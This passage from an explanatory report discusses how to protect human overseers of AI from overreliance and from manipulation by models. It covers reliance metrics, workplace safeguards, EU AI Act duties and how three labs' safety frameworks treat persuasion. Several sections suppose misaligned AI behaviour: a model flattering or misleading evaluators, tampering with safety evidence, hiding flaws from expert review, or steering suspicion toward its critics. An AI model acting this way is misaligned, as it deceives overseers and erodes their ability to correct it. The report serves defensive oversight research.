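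Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, are each right 70 percent of the time at first. The assistant is right on 160 transcripts. Each reviewer starts out wrong on 48 of these, and their relative AI reliance (RAIR) is measured on those 48. The assistant is wrong on another 40. Each reviewer starts out right on 28 of these, and their relative self-reliance (RSR) is measured on those 28. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither reviewer changes a verdict that the assistant agrees with. Both then receive a remedy, such as a warning, and review a second, equally difficult set of transcripts.

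| Reviewer | RAIR | RSR | RAIR + RSR | Final verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the remedy | 36 of 48 (75%) | 14 of 28 (50%) | 125 | 162 of 200 |
| Ana, after | 34 of 48 (71%) | 21 of 28 (75%) | 146 | 167 of 200 |
| Ben, after | 22 of 48 (46%) | 21 of 28 (75%) | 121 | 155 of 200 |

If a reviewer can tell good advice from bad, their RAIR and RSR will add up to more than 100. Someone who switches to the assistant's answer at random, say 60 percent of the time, will have a RAIR of 60 and an RSR of 40, and any other rate of random switching also gives a total of 100. Ana has become better at telling good advice from bad, while Ben's total has hardly changed, so he has mostly become more distrustful. A team that measured only self-reliance would miss this difference and conclude that the remedy had worked equally well for both.

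Even Ana's improvement might not be worthwhile in daily work, where the assistant makes fewer mistakes. If it is wrong on 2 percent of 1,000 transcripts, the remedy will lead Ana to resist 3.5 more of its errors but miss about 12 more of its corrections. The remedy is therefore worthwhile only if accepting one of the assistant's errors does at least 3.5 times as much harm as missing a correction. For Ben, it must do about 25 times as much. The team could accept this tradeoff when an error would mean calling a dangerous model safe, but reject it for routine checks.

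The team also needs enough cases. When each RSR is based on only 28 cases, a rise from 50 to 75 percent in one reviewer is barely distinguishable from luck, so the team should pool results from many reviewers. It should also give the remedy to a randomly chosen half of them, because everyone may improve with practice. All the reviewers already have one of the safeguards, because they write down a verdict before seeing the assistant's. To measure that safeguard's effect, the team would need another group that sees the assistant's verdict from the start. It would have to compare the groups' final accuracy, because RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without a first answer.

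## Workplace rules and legal duties that could protect overseers

Employers can also protect overseers' judgment by changing the conditions they work in, and the law can require employers to do so. Hardly anyone has tested such measures on people who oversee AI, so the evidence has to come from other jobs in which people watch for rare faults, handle disturbing material or must stay independent of what they inspect.

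### Limits on hours, rotation and work in pairs

People's attention to rare events fades quickly. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report the few times it took a double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour, but people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse. Under EU aviation security rules, staff who check baggage by X-ray should not normally look at images for more than 20 minutes without a break of at least 10 minutes.

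Approving a coding agent's requests all day is much like watching that pointer, so a similar limit would probably help. It would suit other oversight work less well, because an evaluator following one long transcript may lose more by stopping halfway than by getting tired.

Rotation is meant to stop inspectors from growing too close to what they inspect. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, and EU law generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. But newcomers also miss things. In 2004, the accounting researchers Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found that fraudulent financial reporting was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client than later, and found no sign that long relationships made it more likely.

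Similarly, an evaluator who is new to a model would not remember how its predecessors failed. Rotation might also come too late. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, people who used the warm ones came to see them as more of a friend by the end of the first week. A laboratory could instead keep its experienced evaluators in place and have someone who has never worked with the model decide disputed cases.

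Working in pairs helps only if the second person checks independently. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give more than 5,000 doses of medicine, most of which needed a second nurse's check under hospital policy. The second nurse worked independently in only about 1 percent of those cases. In more than 90 percent, the first nurse had already shared information that could steer the check. Among doses that required a check, those that got one were not significantly less likely to involve an error. Two evaluators who read a model's account together do the same weak kind of check and take twice the staff time.

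### Outside reviewers and confidential reports

A colleague from outside the project has less stake in its success and may never have used the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires that outsiders who review its risk reports have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. They should also know how safety tests can give misleading results. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including any disagreements, within 30 days.

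Anthropic has to commission such a review only when its report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, can also request one. The reviewers start from Anthropic's report, so if a model misled the people who wrote it, the reviewers could repeat the mistake. They would be more likely to catch it if they could also read raw transcripts that they selected at random.

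Confidential reporting can reveal problems before they do damage. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. This gives pilots a reason to report near misses that nobody else would have heard about.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and to update its board every quarter. Anthropic (2026) also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives legal protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger. An annotator who works through a contractor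 may not be protected, because the Act covers employees.

These channels exist for reporting a company's wrongdoing. An evaluator who suspects they have started to trust a model too much has no breach to report, and may expect to lose interesting work by mentioning it. A reporting system closer to NASA's would let them say "I approved this too easily" without affecting their career, and the laboratory could then recheck the approval.

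### Support for people who handle harmful material

Some red-teamers and annotators find their work distressing, which could affect how they judge a model. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that existing research on content moderators, emergency responders and others whose jobs expose them to trauma could help red-teamers. It reports that moderators' symptoms can continue long after the work ends. Support that stops when a contract ends would therefore miss some of the harm.

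Moderators have gained some support through the courts. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators that the work had damaged their mental health. It also agreed to provide weekly sessions with a mental health professional for moderators who saw graphic material every day, as well as monthly group sessions and tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white.

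Some evidence supports the black-and-white display. In 2019, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan of Google tested it on moderators during their ordinary work and found that it significantly changed the material's emotional impact. Fully blurring the images made the job harder. Red-teamers mostly read text, so a black-and-white display would do little for them. A laboratory could have a second model summarise the worst passages, but the evaluator would then rely on that model's description of the evidence.

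Pendse and colleagues propose measures that fit red-teaming better. One is de-roling, in which people step out of a character they have played, as actors do after a performance. Someone who has spent the afternoon writing as an extremist might finish by describing the session in their own voice. They also recommend presenting the work as part of a mission to protect users and society, and giving red-teamers more secure employment. They based these proposals on comparisons with similar professions and did not test them on red-teamers.

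Secure employment has the clearest connection to good judgment, because a tester who could lose the next contract has a reason not to report an unwelcome result. A sense of mission might help someone persist through unpleasant work, or it might make it harder for them to admit that the work is affecting them.

### Reliability programmes for nuclear workers

The nuclear industry monitors its staff much more closely than other employers do. Before a worker can enter the protected area of an American nuclear power plant unescorted, the operator must check their identity, employment, credit and criminal record and arrange a psychological assessment. It then tests workers at random for drugs and alcohol, and trains them to notice and report worrying behaviour in one another. Workers must also report their own arrests. The Department of Energy has a stricter programme for people with access to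 nuclear weapons or weapons material, who must requalify every year with a medical assessment and a review by their supervisor.

Fatigue rules generally limit operators and others whose work affects safety to 16 hours of work in any 24 and 72 hours in any seven days, and allow them to declare themselves too tired to work. Laboratories could easily copy these rules, since they don't require anyone to investigate an employee's private life.

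It is hard to tell how well the screening works. The physician Herbert Abrams reported in 1991 that the American military had been removing thousands of people a year from nuclear duties, many of them for abusing drugs or alcohol. The programme was clearly finding people with problems, but nobody can say how many serious nuclear accidents these removals prevented, because such accidents are very rare and no country has run a comparison group without screening.

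Screening individuals can also miss a problem that a whole group shares. In 2014, the US Air Force announced that about 90 missile launch officers at a base in Montana were suspected of cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about it. All had to meet the military's reliability standards to do their jobs. Investigators put much of the blame on commanders who had demanded perfect scores. A laboratory that rewards quick approvals could have the same problem even if each of its evaluators is healthy and honest.

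These programmes look for addiction, debt, illness and disloyalty. An evaluator whose trust in a model has gradually grown over six months would probably pass every check. A laboratory would have to test evaluators' verdicts on cases with known answers to find that person, which is much less intrusive than reading their medical records.

People who are screened give up a good deal of privacy, and someone who loses their clearance while ill may find that colleagues treat them differently afterwards. American disability law allows employers to require medical examinations of current staff only when these are job-related and necessary for the business. A nuclear operator can meet that test more easily than a company that wants to check whether its engineers are too attached to a chatbot.

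People who expect to lose their job if they admit to a problem may hide it. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed a psychiatric illness from his employer deliberately crashed an airliner, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that he had probably feared losing his career and income if he reported the illness. This fear would be a particular problem in AI oversight, because the people a laboratory most needed to hear from would also risk the most by speaking.

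Even a fairly accurate screen for distorted judgment would mostly flag the wrong people. In a hypothetical laboratory of 2,000 employees, contact with a model has seriously distorted the judgment of 20. A screen that catches 70 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 14 of the 20, along with 99 employees whose judgment is sound. If supervisors also mistook disagreement for unreliability and removed 15 of the laboratory's most outspoken critics, the laboratory would lose more critics than misled employees.

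Congress acted on a similar worry in 1992, when it barred US military commanders from ordering mental health evaluations to punish whistleblowers. AI could make this kind of abuse harder to spot. Anthropic says in its policy that it will keep logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees. This could expose real sabotage, but a misaligned model doing the searching could direct suspicion at the people most likely to stop it, much like the AI adviser in the story about the politician. People should therefore check the underlying records before acting on the model's report.

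### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical responsibility, explains that overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

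"High-risk" is a legal category that covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk just because it is powerful. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market, which is when laboratory evaluators do most of their work. Article 14 therefore does more to protect a doctor who uses a diagnostic system than the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release.

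It does not yet protect the doctor either. According to The National Law Review, the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

The duty concerning automation bias is also weak. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in their 2025 paper *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law requires system builders to make awareness of the bias possible but does not directly regulate the risk that it will mislead someone. A builder can add a warning to the manual but has little control over the user's deadlines and caseload, which may cause the bias. In experiments, general warnings about AI errors had mixed results, and trained physicians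 still accepted errors from ChatGPT.

A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach. If a doctor approves a wrong diagnosis, it is hard to show whether the doctor was unaware of automation bias or knew about it and made the mistake anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research and hold both builders and users of the systems accountable. One such standard could require a hospital to plant errors and measure how often its staff reject them.

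Tambone and colleagues argue that an employer can't meaningfully require someone to supervise a system without giving them the time, information, training and authority to do it. They also argue that the law may reasonably expect different things of two clinicians with the same validated AI tool if one has training and support and the other has neither. By the same reasoning, when an evaluator with ten days and a shared connection misses a fault, whoever set those terms is partly responsible.

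Article 14 imposes a firmer duty when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because the nurses' second checks were rarely independent. A laboratory could require the same confirmation before anyone dismisses a failed safety test.

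### The EU code of practice on harmful manipulation

The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models through a separate part of the Act. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers".

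The second group could arguably include the executives who decide whether to release a model. This isn't stated in the code, which may have been written with ministers and generals in mind. But a developer that took the wording seriously would test whether its model could sway voters and whether it could talk a safety officer out of a justified objection.

The code also asks developers to promote a healthy attitude to risk among their staff. This includes giving risk assessors enough independence to work without bias, allowing them to challenge decisions, and telling workers every year about the company's whistleblowing policy. These measures would protect overseers mainly from their managers. They would help against a persuasive model only if someone had already noticed that it was misleading people.

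### How three laboratories treat manipulation

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework that explains how they handle severe risks. They treat manipulation quite differently:

| Company and framework | Treatment of manipulation | Provisions closest to protecting staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | An exploratory danger level for misuse | Risk assessments of internal use once a model might evade basic oversight |
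| OpenAI, May 2026 | A listed risk with no danger levels | Danger levels for loss of control, including flaws that survive expert review |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | No separate danger level | A warning that AI could manipulate safety evidence; outside review |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most specific provision. It sets a danger level for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that severe, large-scale harm can reasonably be expected. The company calls this level exploratory and recommends only moderate security, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself.

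The framework classifies manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model against other people. In a March post about its experiments, Google DeepMind (2026) described the purpose of the danger level in the same way. Misuse safeguards are compulsory only when the company releases a model to outsiders, and the full assessment comes before the first such release. Employees could therefore have worked with a highly manipulative model for months before that assessment.

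Google may also consider whether rival models on the market are equally capable, since one more would then add little risk to the public. That reasoning wouldn't protect Google's own reviewers, who depend on its model for their work and are just as likely to be misled by it however persuasive rival models are.

The framework's part on misalignment does cover internal use. It applies once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. Google DeepMind then assesses the risk periodically and can add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. These rules should cover a model that misled its reviewers to avoid correction, but they might not cover one that misled them through flattery or overconfidence, because it would need no stealth.

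In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, previously one of its main risk categories, from its Preparedness Framework. It argued that the problem needed society-level solutions and did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be "shifting its approach" and might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument entirely unconvincing.

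OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with the EU code. The framework sets three danger levels each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still early in working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The framework's definition of manipulation gives examples such as election interference but, unlike the EU code, doesn't mention influential decision-makers.

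Monitoring after release can't protect the people who approve the release, because they have already made their decision by then. It may still be a sensible way to find a propaganda campaign, which leaves a pattern across many accounts.

OpenAI's danger levels for loss of control are more useful to overseers. A model reaches the second level if it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, for example by inserting subtle flaws that survive expert review. This level accounts for the possibility that a competent reviewer will miss a hidden flaw, but it doesn't cover models that mislead reviewers about flaws in plain view.

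OpenAI may change these rules again. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The immediate reason for the rewrite was that a model had come close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks, so the new version won't necessarily restore persuasion to the framework.

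Anthropic's policy has no danger level for manipulation, but it comes closest to describing the problem overseers face. It warns that AI systems widely used at AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence used to assess their safety. It recommends that the whole industry examine whether models have tampered with key evidence once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment. Anthropic says it can't commit to following such industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

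The policy also concentrates on evidence, but a model could leave every log intact and still persuade a tired evaluator to interpret the logs in its favor. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to check the evaluator's conclusion as well as the log, for instance by giving the same log to someone who hasn't seen the model's explanation.

None of the three frameworks has a rule meant mainly to protect employees' judgment from the company's own models. They deal more with the danger that employees pose. OpenAI screens its staff and watches for unusual activity, and Google DeepMind relies on background checks and restricted access to prevent misuse by insiders. Both companies could extend their existing procedures to provide this protection. Google DeepMind already measures how far its models can change people's minds, and could run those experiments on its own evaluators before using a new model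 internally.
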